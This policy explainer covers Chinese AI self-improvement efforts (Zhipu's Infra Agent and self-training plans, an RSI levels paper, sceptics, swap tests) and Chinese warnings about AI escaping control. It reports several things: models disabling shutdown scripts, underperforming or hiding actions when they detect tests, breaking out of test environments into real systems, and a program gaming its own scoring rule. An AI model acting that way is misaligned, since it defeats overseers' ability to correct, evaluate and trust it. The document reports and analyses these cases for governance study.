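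Zhipu gave much of the work to an "Infra Agent" that ran on GLM-5.3, a sibling of the model being served. The agent looked for bottlenecks, proposed changes and wrote some of the code. Two weeks after GLM-5.3-Flash first ran on the Chinese chips, the cluster was handling all of the model's live traffic. Throughput, the amount of work the system completes in a given time, had roughly tripled (Tang put the increase at 3.2 times).

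Tang said the agent usually got stuck because it could not work out why a change had made things worse, and seldom because it could not write code. If the only feedback is that throughput has fallen by 20%, an agent can't identify which part of the system is at fault or what to test next. A full test of the system also took hours. An agent can try eight ideas a day if each test takes three hours, compared with 1,440 if each takes a minute.

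Zhipu's solution was "dense feedback". Its engineers built tools that the agent could call whenever it needed to answer one of three questions, as Phoenix's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) ("Tang Jie: Zhipu has achieved a minimal RSI loop") explains:

- Did the system compute the right answer?
- Where did the time go?
- Which option is faster, and under what conditions?

Each answer had to be about a specific piece of code or a specific setting, take little time and few resources to get, and be objectively checkable. Zhipu found that giving the agent every available log and measurement could make it harder for the agent to decide what to do.

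For example, the agent fixed a delay in how Zhipu's system moves data between chips. A model that reads a long text stores intermediate results so that it does not have to start again for every new word. Zhipu's system uses different groups of chips for different stages of a request, so the stored results have to move between them. This transfer should have run while the system was sending work to the specialised parts of the model, but the two did not overlap, and in some cases the transfer added more than 30% to the time taken. The agent followed the chain of instructions through two programming languages and found that one part of the program never released a lock, so the transfer had to wait. After the repair, the transfer added less than 1%.

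The agent also found that another piece of code did the same calculation four times, and rewrote it to run 1.71 times as fast. A third fix corrected rounding errors that built up as texts grew longer. Zhipu contributed that fix to an open-source project, so its competitors can use it too.

The threefold gain is impressive, but Zhipu started with a new model on unfamiliar chips, where there were probably many easy improvements to find. Zhipu said the finished system came close to mainstream Nvidia hardware in cost per token and in how fully it used the chips, so the agent mostly helped Zhipu catch up with what others had already achieved. Ifanr does not report what the same engineers could have done in two weeks without the agent, although Zhipu says GLM has completed tasks that used to take senior teams several weeks.

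The project also did not make GLM-5.3-Flash more intelligent. Still, a faster serving system can speed up research, because it frees chips for experiments and reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt huge numbers of tasks. The project supports Liang Wenfeng's argument that AI is reducing Nvidia's advantage in software. If agents can write the software that Chinese chips lack, China gets more out of the chips it has. But American labs can use agents in the same way, and they have more chips.

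Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from RSI, but that the smallest possible loop already existed, in which the model improves the system that serves it. People still set the goals, built the feedback tools and reviewed every high-risk change. He thought the engineer's job was changing from solving problems to designing the feedback that lets an agent solve them.

### Zhipu's plan for a self-trained model

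Four days before Tang's post, Zhipu announced that it was raising about $5 billion (33.5 billion yuan), some $2 billion of it from new shares and $3 billion from interest-free bonds that can be exchanged for shares. Chen Junda (2026), in *335亿！智谱拿下新融资，押注RSI* ("33.5 billion! Zhipu raises new funds and bets on RSI"), reports that 60% of the money is for the next GLM model, the self-training programme, large-scale training, the computing power to serve customers, and other infrastructure. Several Chinese reports said that this 60% was for RSI, but Zhipu did not say how much would go to self-training alone.

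The 60% still comes to about HK$23.5 billion, roughly 21 times Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026. Zhipu expects to spend all the money by the middle of 2028. It sold the new shares at HK$714 each, less than half the price it got in July. Investors were therefore willing to fund the plan but had become less enthusiastic about the company.

Zhipu calls the programme "fully self-training" (完全自训练), one of the four priorities Tang gave his staff in July. The announcement defined it as training the next GLM in environments that the previous GLM built. QbitAI's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* ("Zhipu gives an early preview of GLM-6.0") describes the programme's three parts.

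The first is data. Models will compete to produce training examples, and Zhipu will filter these by applying rules, running any code they contain and using other models to judge them. People will check only a sample. The remaining examples will be used in every stage of training, including the initial stage, when a model learns from a huge body of text.

The second part is the training environment, a set of tasks that a model can practise on and be scored on. Agents will collect tasks from real work, attempt them, write the programs that mark the answers and make sure each task has a solution. Zhipu already trains GLM-5.3 on tasks that would take an engineer several days, and people could not write enough of those by hand.

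The third part is infrastructure, where the Infra Agent has already started work. Tang's team thinks the first and third parts can reinforce each other, because each engineering job an agent completes could become training material for its successor.

All of this happens on computers, so it is much closer to the American idea of RSI than to the loop that Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described, in which a robot learns from handling objects.

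Zhipu also had a commercial reason to promise something new. According to JRJ's *50亿美元融资背后，智谱在赌一个怎样的未来？* (2026) ("What future is Zhipu betting on with its $5 billion?"), GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from reinforcement learning after the base model was trained. Critics had said the company only knew how to do this later stage of training. Tang responded at a results briefing in August that the next generation, GLM-6.0, would aim at self-evolution.

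At the same briefing, Zhipu's managers said that the hardest part would be getting a model to evaluate itself well enough to determine when to stop training and how to correct its mistakes. Zimubang's *智谱要用50亿美元织一张网* (2026) ("Zhipu wants to weave a net with $5 billion"), which reports the remark, also warns that a model may overrate its own work and may get worse with each round if it trains on too much of its own output. Zhipu's plan addresses part of the problem by running code and checking samples of the data by hand. Those checks work well for programming, but it is harder to see what would replace them for work with no clear right answer.

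By November Tang had gone further and called RSI a critical path to AGI. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang also warned of new risks for human oversight. The two remarks are connected, because people do less of the checking in section after section of Zhipu's plan.

### The five levels

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers tried to put the different claims about self-improvement in order. Their paper, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, sets out five levels of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Ifanr's *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026) ("What is RSI, the term all over the internet?") lists Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University, ByteDance and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory among their institutions.

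The levels describe how many of the decisions about improvement people have handed over to the AI.

| Level | What the AI does | An example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out an improvement that people have designed | It runs a training recipe that an engineer wrote |
| 2 | Finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them | It discovers why a program is slow and rewrites it |
| 3 | Decides what it should learn next | It creates practice tasks in areas where it is weak |
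| 4 | Turns experience from real use into lasting changes | It learns from users' corrections and keeps what it has learned |
| 5 | Changes the process of improvement itself | It finds a better way to choose and test new ideas, and its successors use it |

On this scale, Zhipu's Infra Agent seems to be at level 2. It diagnosed faults and chose the repairs, but people decided what it worked on and how to measure success. Fully self-training aims for level 3, because GLM would help decide what its successor practises.

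The researchers also sorted 491 existing papers by level, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). They put 75.4% of the papers at levels 1 and 2, and only 5.9%, about 29, at level 5. These figures measure what has been studied, not how many systems can keep improving themselves. The researchers still regard lasting gains over several generations of models as an open problem.

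*The Last AI Built by Humans* predicts that programming will be the clearest route to recursive self-improvement, because a test can show within seconds whether a change to a program works. Feedback in robotics, science and medicine is slower and costs more. Liang Wenfeng bet on mathematics and code for the same reason, which counts against the view that AI must first learn from the physical world. The paper also has a practical aim that suits companies with few chips. It looks at how recursive self-improvement could help with the rising cost of developing advanced models, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*.

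The ladder measures how much control the AI has over the process, not how fast the process runs, so it is of limited use for judging whether a lead in AI would compound. A level 5 system might find a slightly better research method once a year, while a lab full of level 2 agents might double its speed in months. People could still set the objectives, protect the tests, ration computing power and refuse to release a new version at level 5, so reaching that level does not mean they have lost control.

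Other researchers have started to use the scale. For example, *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for robots, places its method at the first three levels and does not claim that it reaches the fifth.

### The Chinese sceptics

Qu Ao, who works on self-improving agents, thinks recursive self-improvement (RSI) is so far a gimmick (噱头). He does not deny that AI is improving AI, but he objects to people using the term for what he calls continual self-improvement, in which an agent uses its experience to update its memory, its tools or sometimes the model. Strict RSI also requires the AI to help build its successor, and Qu thinks only parts of that process work today.

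He bases this partly on his own experiments. In a project called CORAL, several agents did research together, shared what they found and refined their methods. They improved a great deal at first but gradually got stuck on longer tasks. Qu compares them to a person who gets through a project using good notes but remembers little of it afterwards. The underlying model had learned nothing from the experience the agents recorded. When his team also trained the model on that experience, it got past some of the limits.

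Qu also explains that success in one field may not carry over to another, because results are easier to judge in some fields than in others. It is easy to tell whether a program has become faster. When agents run a simulated company, the results of a decision may take a long time to appear, and some of the agents Qu tested went bankrupt. With writing, people disagree about what is good. Zhipu's two-week success was on work whose results are easy to judge. AI research includes both easy and hard cases, since an agent can measure a program's speed but has to use judgement to decide which research question is worth a month of computing time.

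Zhao Zhimin, a member of Datawhale, a Chinese AI learning community, wrote the Huxiu explainer that set four tests for self-improvement. He found no public evidence that an improved system was better at making further improvements. His best example of a working loop is AIDE², in which one AI agent rewrites the software around another agent that does research. It ran unsupervised for eight days and produced seven successive improvements, which also helped on new tasks, but nobody has shown that the seventh version was better than the first at improving an agent.

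Zhao also worries about cheating. In 1981 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could write and revise its own rules. One rule earned a very high score by listing itself as responsible for other rules' discoveries. Zhao concludes that the system being improved must not control its own tests. This is a serious problem for fully self-training, in which GLM will write many of the programs that grade its successor's work.

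Ifanr is suspicious for a different reason. It suggests that alarming talk about RSI helps leading AI companies raise money and justify rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. That may explain some of the publicity, and Zhipu's financing shows that the term can attract money in China too. But Zhipu's motives don't determine whether its agent made the servers faster.

The technical objections are stronger, and they are right about the public evidence. But they do not rule out that a lead could grow, because a lab with better tools can pull ahead without strictly recursive self-improvement.

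### Evidence that would show true recursion

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a "swap test" of whether a newer AI is better than an older one at improving AI systems. Researchers give both AIs the same starting system and budget, ask each to improve it, and measure the results on tasks that neither AI had access to while working. This is more revealing than a higher score for each new model, because people may have found the improvements or the company may have used more chips.

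Suppose an older AI and a newer one each start with a model that scores 50 on some test, and both raise the score to 54. The newer AI may be better at many things, but it is no better at improving models. It would be better at this if it raised the score to 56 instead. To show that the gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that each new AI's advantage over the last keeps growing, after accounting for all the resources used.

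Few researchers have run this test, which partly explains the lack of evidence that Zhao found. Chen and colleagues, who work at American universities, examined 90 studies that described their own systems as RSI. Only 22% had run the whole process at least twice to check the results, so many of the reported gains could be partly due to luck. Of the 114 studies in their full set, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four had compared the old and new versions from the same starting point and with the same budget.

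*RSI-Env* (November 2026) comes closer to showing a loop in action. An agent that scored 82% on a set of factual questions rewrote the software around its model and reached 85%. The updated agent then wrote 48 training examples, trained the model on them and reached 88%. Each version built on the one before, but the second gain was no larger than the first, and the two steps used different methods. In other experiments, stronger AIs did not consistently produce better improvements, and gains on one test sometimes came with losses elsewhere.

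Zhipu is well placed to run its own swap test. When GLM-6.0 is ready, the company could give it and GLM-5.3 identical copies of the original, untuned serving system, with the same feedback tools and chips, and two weeks each. If GLM-6.0 achieved a much larger gain with no more human help, that would be evidence that it is better at improving systems through this kind of engineering. Zhipu could then have each model train a small model from the same starting point, which would test the part of AI research that matters more for a compounding lead.

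## Chinese warnings that self-improving AI could escape control

On 14 September 2026, the day after Zhipu announced that GLM would help train its own successor, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) warned that self-improving AI might escape human control. TC260 is a Chinese standards body that works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. Writers in the Party press and several leading scientists have described the same danger. Like many people in American AI companies, they think AI may be starting to speed up its own development. But they focus more on whether anyone will be able to control the resulting AI than on which country builds it first.

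### TC260's framework

TC260 writes in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势), as models and algorithms learn, optimise themselves and recursively improve. The committee asks people to watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. TC260 drafted the framework with research institutes, companies and a technical centre of the regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released").

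The claim about acceleration goes beyond the public evidence. Zhao Zhimin, writing the same month, found no public proof that improved AIs were better at improving AI. TC260 gives no measurements in the preface, though the companies that helped with the drafting may know of unpublished results. 态势 can also mean a tendency that is only taking shape, so the drafters may have meant something weaker than the English suggests.

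TC260 has published an edition of its AI safety framework every September since *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), compares what the first two editions said about losing control of AI.

| Edition | Loss of control | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Nobody can rule out that a future AI will obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control | None, as the first edition |
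| 2.0, September 2025 | AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Grades of risk; effects on jobs and ethics |
| 3.0, September 2026 | AI already shows a self-accelerating trend; some models have reportedly resisted being shut down | Much more on agents and robots |

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, treats the finer classification and grading of risks as the main changes in the second edition. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes a move from a static list of risks to managing AI over its whole life cycle. The third edition's main novelty is that TC260 now writes about loss of control partly in the present tense. It describes three kinds of behaviour that people in the industry have reported:

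- Some models, told to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task.
- Some worked out that they were in a test, then did worse on purpose or hid what they had done, to get a better assessment.
- Some broke out of a test environment through a flaw and intruded into real systems outside, to raise their scores.

TC260 does not name the models. The last item may refer to an incident in July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Chinese models can do similar things. The Straits Times also reports that in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

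This bears on whether self-improvement would be safe, although none of it is recursive self-improvement. A lab that lets one model build the next has to rely on tests to find out what the new model can do and whether it obeys. If models can recognise a test and hide their abilities, the lab may approve a successor it should have rejected. TC260 says such behaviour casts doubt on whether safety evaluations are valid.

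Faster progress makes the problem worse because it leaves less time for safety testing. In the first section's rising-rate example, AI doubles in capability after 12 months, then after another 6, 3 and 1.5. If a thorough safety evaluation takes three months, testers finish with the first new model three months before the second arrives, and with the second just as the third arrives. They are only halfway through the third when the fourth arrives. The lab can then wait, skip some tests or have AI do the testing, but using AI again raises the question of whether it is honest.

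The framework also helps explain a phrase that Xi Jinping used in July 2026 but did not explain, "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). TC260 uses "inherent" for flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities, and includes AI deceiving testers and refusing instructions. "Secondary" covers effects on society, the environment and ethics, and the possibility that AI escapes human control. An earlier edition already used these categories, so Xi's speechwriters probably took the phrase from the regulators. That supports Rebecca Arcesati's suggestion that Xi may have had flaws in the models in mind, though he could have used the official categories without thinking of any specific risk in them.

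The framework still puts innovation and development ahead of safety. TC260 calls them "the first priority" (第一要务) and wants regulators to use sandboxes, controlled settings in which companies can try new products and correct mistakes. It also lists American-style export controls among the inherent safety risks, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. The same category includes models that disable their own shutdown scripts.

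### What TC260 asks of developers

TC260 divides responsibility among model developers, service providers and users, and has separate guidelines for each stage. It wants them to grade a system's risk by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, and to match safeguards to the grade. It wants particular care taken to keep agents' behaviour from getting out of control. It also proposes work on shared rules for catastrophic AI risks.

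Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that companies do not have to follow the framework, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. Ignoring it is therefore risky for a company, even though it breaks no rule.

In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued more specific guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and that users should keep the final say over its decisions. That is easier with an agent that books flights or moves money than with the kind Zhipu used on its servers, which might try hundreds of changes in a day. Zhipu's engineers reviewed only the high-risk changes, which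 still requires someone to decide which changes are high-risk.

### The essay in Qiushi

Qiushi published a starker warning on 16 November 2026, in Qing Yuan's (青原) essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The essay is mostly about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons, poor countries' lack of computing power, and the weakness of international rules. But at the end of a paragraph on cross-border risks, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraint. Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发, zhineng baofa), AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations, and there might even be major risks to human survival.

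Translators disagree about 智能爆发. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, translates it as "intelligence explosion" but notes that some Chinese readers take it as the looser "intelligence burst". 爆发 describes a volcano erupting or a war breaking out, and businesspeople use it for a market that suddenly starts growing fast. The closer match for "explosion" is 爆炸. *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Risks to human survival and research on frontier AI"; Sina Finance, 2026), an August column summarising Western writing on the subject, uses 智能爆炸 for a stage in which automated researchers make ten years of progress in one year or less.

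So Qing Yuan could have used a more exact term but did not. The grammar also fits "burst" quite well, because Qing Yuan says that AI might develop unwanted goals during a 智能爆发, but not that the 智能爆发 itself is only a possibility. It is easier to take a boom in AI for granted than a runaway process that no lab has yet shown to exist.

Earlier in the essay, however, Qing Yuan describes AI as able to iterate by itself, says that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, and argues that traditional assessments cannot predict the limits of their abilities. After that passage, a reader would naturally connect 智能爆发 with self-improvement, so "explosion" is probably closer to the intended meaning. It is unclear from the essay whether Qing Yuan expects AI progress to accelerate itself, as I. J. Good did. The warning about human survival is equally clear in either translation.

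### Who Qing Yuan is, and how much the essay counts

Qiushi gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan, which may be the pen name of a Party writing team. If so, Qing Yuan's essay is more than a single scholar's opinion, but no senior official has taken personal responsibility for it. By contrast, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay in Qiushi under his own name in April 2026.

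Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The passage says AI could threaten human survival, and it appeared in Qiushi, whose editors choose what Party officials read. On 27 November the journal's website ran *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), which reprinted the passage word for word and directed readers to the full essay.

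Chinese officials had raised the idea before. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in July 2023 that people must be able to press "the stop button at critical moments". After the second edition of TC260's framework came out, an expert commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website said the framework's principle on loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival. By November 2026, the same fear had appeared in the Party's main theoretical journal.

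Others reply that the essay may express only the journal's view, and that one sentence in a long piece on global governance is not a change of policy. The way officials repeat agreed phrases supports them. Qing Yuan and TC260 both call for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", in wording taken almost exactly from Xi's July speech. The sentence about an intelligence explosion (智能爆发) and human survival does not come from that speech and has not become a set phrase that officials must repeat. The reprint by the same journal does not change this. If ministers or provincial leaders began to use the sentence, that would be much better evidence of a decision by the top leadership.

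Qing Yuan's remedies are also mild for a threat to human survival. Qing Yuan wants better tools for finding risks, red lines that nobody may cross, and room for industry to experiment. Qing Yuan also says countries should first build trust on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. None of those subjects has much to do with an AI that escapes control, though starting with them may be realistic diplomacy. Qing Yuan wants governance to keep up with fast-moving technology by becoming faster, so that innovation and risk control advance together, and does not call for slowing the technology down.

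The essay could have been timed for diplomacy. Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen three days after it came out, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. A warning in Qiushi could have prepared officials for such talks. However, the essay also attacks unnamed countries for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, which would be an odd way to prepare for a compromise with Washington.

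### Other fears in Beijing

Some observers think China's leaders worry much more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do on its own. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is that AI will help humans tear society apart. Chen Yixin's essay of September 2026 fits this reading. Rao reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) that Chen listed six main risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Chen also warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

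Chen's essay in Qiushi that April was about threats to China in general. Trivium China (2026) lists his six categories of threat, which range from foreign-backed subversion to the technology contest between great powers. None of them is AI escaping control, although Chen wrote that the use of AI in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran showed its tremendous impact on "future warfare and human civilization".

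*Chinese Assessments of AI*, by the European specialists Arcesati and Creemers, examines Chinese texts from the period after ChatGPT appeared. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University found that managing risk was a first priority, particularly where undesirable content or national security might threaten the regime. Neither specialist discusses AI escaping human control. Officials have since added that risk, in TC260's framework and the Qiushi essay, while keeping all their older concerns.

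### Zeng Yi on superintelligence

Zeng Yi has probably warned about superintelligence for longer and more openly than any other prominent scientist in China. He is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which helped start the Wuhan programme, and heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. In 2023 he signed an international call to pause giant AI experiments and a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

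On 9 January 2026 People's Daily published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why is the world paying attention to superintelligent AI?"), a dialogue between Zeng and one of the newspaper's commentators. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) gives excerpts in English. Zeng treats AGI as a tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence. He thinks superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and be more like a living thing, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people often could not understand.

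Zeng argues that a superintelligence might have goals that differ slightly from human values, and that its great abilities would magnify even a small difference into a catastrophe. He thinks the usual way of teaching models human values, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the ones they prefer, will probably not work on something much more intelligent than its teachers. He would like such a machine to develop its own empathy and moral intuition rather than merely obey outside rules. He concludes that it is better "to slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation for safety.

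Zeng's belief that a superintelligence would be conscious is the most doubtful part of his argument, but the argument does not depend on it. A model may disable a shutdown script simply because it cannot finish its task if someone turns it off. His remedy is also vague. Nobody knows how to give a machine moral intuition or how to tell real empathy from a good imitation, and TC260's reports of models that deceive their testers make real empathy look even harder to verify.

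The dialogue suggests little more than that the paper's editors found the subject acceptable. It was not an editorial, and China Daily added a note that the views were not necessarily its own. Still, the Party's main newspaper published Zeng's recommendation to go slower ten months before Qing Yuan wrote about human survival without making that recommendation.

### Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and China's safety institute

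Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, said in June 2025 that large models will deceive people once they become intelligent enough, and called for attention to existential risks. He expects AI to move into robots soon after language models. But a model can deceive people without a body, so the danger he describes could come well before the embodied general intelligence that many Chinese scientists are waiting for.

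Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University, said on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. At the same event, Zeng raised a separate, technical problem, saying there was no practical way to keep a superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

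All three are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which scientists and policy experts founded in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, which collects many of these remarks, says all three have expressed concern that superhuman AI could be deadly. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence and so looks for statements that make Chinese cooperation seem likely. The quotations have dates and references, but a list of encouraging remarks cannot show how common such views are among Chinese scientists.

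CnAISDA brings well-connected people together and gives foreigners someone to talk to. Its influence on policy is harder to judge. The word "development" in its name reflects the official line that safety must not hold innovation back. Its leaders can speak more freely than ministry officials, partly because their statements don't commit the government.

### How soon it could happen

These warnings differ on timing. TC260 thinks acceleration has begun, and Qing Yuan sees signs of escape in today's models. Yao links deception to AI reaching a certain level of intelligence but gives no date. Xue worries about how slowly institutions work, regardless of when the danger arrives.

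In 2023 Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction in both the short term and the long term, and that it could take decades to give a superintelligence practical reasons to protect people. In the 2026 dialogue he was calmer about the near future and mainly worried about the long term. He thought developers could deal with short-term risks by attacking their own models, fixing the weaknesses and testing again. However, his examples of these risks were disinformation and leaks of private data, so he may not have changed his mind about extinction.

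Zeng's and TC260's views are more worrying together than separately. If making superintelligence safe takes decades and AI has already begun to accelerate its own development, superintelligence is likely to arrive before the safeguards. Slowing down would then make sense even for a country that was ahead. But both claims are uncertain. If sceptics such as Qu Ao are right about RSI, there may be more time than TC260 fears. AI might also help with safety research, so that it takes less time than Zeng expects, as long as people could trust the AI's work.

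The disagreement affects what a government should do now. Officials who think the danger is far off can fund research and wait, but those who believe current models are escaping their constraints need compulsory tests, people with the power to stop a project, and emergency plans.

### What has followed in practice

Beijing's actions so far fit the first group better. Developers may hire outside bodies to assess safety, and The Straits Times reports that under Chinese standards outside experts would also test and audit open models. These measures are weaker than a rule barring the sale of advanced models until independent testers have checked whether they resist shutdown or hide their abilities. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. China's existing binding rules for chatbots mostly cover what the chatbots say, including about politics.

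Testing before release would also miss part of the danger, because a self-improving system could cause trouble inside the lab while it trains its successor, before the company has anything to release. In Zhipu's plan for self-training, most of the steps where a person might notice a problem happen inside the company.

China had general provisions for emergency monitoring and response before the latest warnings, and Xi has asked for better ones. The official formula does not specify who would detect a runaway system, what would count as one, or who could order a company to switch it off. Emergencies involving open-weight models would be harder to contain because, as TC260 points out, people can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. DeepSeek, for example, could withdraw a dangerous model from its own servers but not from everyone who had downloaded it.

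Carnegie researchers Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) report in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that, in conversation, influential members of China's AI policy community have expressed growing concern about frontier risks. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, though this is still some way from a draft law.

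For now, TC260 does much of this work. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written when the second edition came out, observed that the Cyberspace Administration had not rushed to pass new binding laws after its generative AI rules, and had kept its influence by updating the framework annually. Voluntary guidance is easy to revise, which helps when the technology changes quickly, but a year between revisions may be too long. The whole jump in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does with little supervision came between TC260's second and third editions.

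## Chinese views of an AGI race and of slowing down

Rules that bind only Chinese labs would not stop an American lab from losing control of its AI. Chinese officials have asked for international rules since at least 2023. They tell foreign audiences that countries should cooperate on AI instead of racing, but they tell scientists and companies at home to seize the initiative.

### The line for foreign audiences

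In October 2023 China's foreign ministry published a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which it supported talks within the United Nations on setting up an international institution to govern AI. The next month China, the United States and other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that international cooperation is the best way to address many of AI's risks.

MIRI's collection of Chinese statements also includes a warning about competition from Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, he said that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore. The term could equally refer to an accident, an arms race or a trade war. Ding wanted countries to agree on robust rules under the UN, so that AI would become "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not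 a Pandora's box.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework "as soon as possible", and China proposed a new international body for AI cooperation. By November 2026 a commentary on the website of the journal Qiushi, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Joining hands to build a just and equitable global AI governance system"), had named the World AI Cooperation Organization (世界人工智能合作组织) alongside the UN as a platform for this work.

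The same commentary calls on countries to oppose stretching "national security" to cover AI, and to oppose any country that puts its own security above that of others. This is a common Chinese objection to American export controls, though the commentary doesn't name the United States. It also defends each state's right to choose its own way of regulating AI instead of following a single template. Beijing therefore wants global rules that leave China to decide how it governs its own companies.

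### The language at home

Three months after Ding spoke in Davos, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must move early and win an advantage in AI. The 2017 national plan had similarly called for a "first-mover advantage".

The two sets of statements are compatible as worded. Ding objected to "reckless" competition, and a foreign ministry spokesman later objected to "vicious" competition, but neither objected to competition in general. A drug company can try to be first to market and still want every company to test its drugs properly. The statements would contradict each other if Chinese leaders told their own officials to get ahead at the expense of safety, or said that the first country to reach AGI would rule the rest. Xi does neither in his published remarks, and he has warned both the Politburo and foreign audiences about AI's risks.

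In practice, pursuing AI safety is in tension with seeking an early lead. Washington can't tell whether Xi wants that lead for exports or for military power, and any advantage China gains comes at another country's expense. Beijing has the same problem with American officials who say they want both safety and "leadership".

### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that leading labs must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed him. According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), Amodei wanted the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit", and at least to promise not to develop biological weapons with AI.

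He also asked for measures against China, warning that America and other countries would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He also wanted stronger action against distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

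Chinese critics mostly responded to these demands. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial the next day. Stan's headline attributes a similar phrase to Beijing, but a newspaper editorial has less authority than a ministry's statement. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global governance of AI.

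Guo said nothing about the pace of AI development in his published answer, though some reports took it as a rejection of a slowdown. According to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), the reporter had asked him about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. The ministry attacked the essay but neither accepted nor ruled out going slower.

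Chinese analysts were blunter. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), telecoms specialist Ma Jihua said the American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Liu Dian of Fudan University's China Institute expected stricter tests and audits to hold back smaller companies more than the leaders, which can afford them. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, saw the proposal as an attempt to keep "a vanishing market lead".

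The Global Times supported this suspicion by listing what Anthropic and OpenAI were doing at the time. Anthropic's plans for a huge share sale had become public the day before the essay, and the company had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud service over ten years. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. The list shows that neither company had slowed down on its own, but it doesn't prove Amodei was insincere, because someone who wants everyone to slow down has good reason to keep going until the others agree. China can use the same reasoning to refuse to slow down first.

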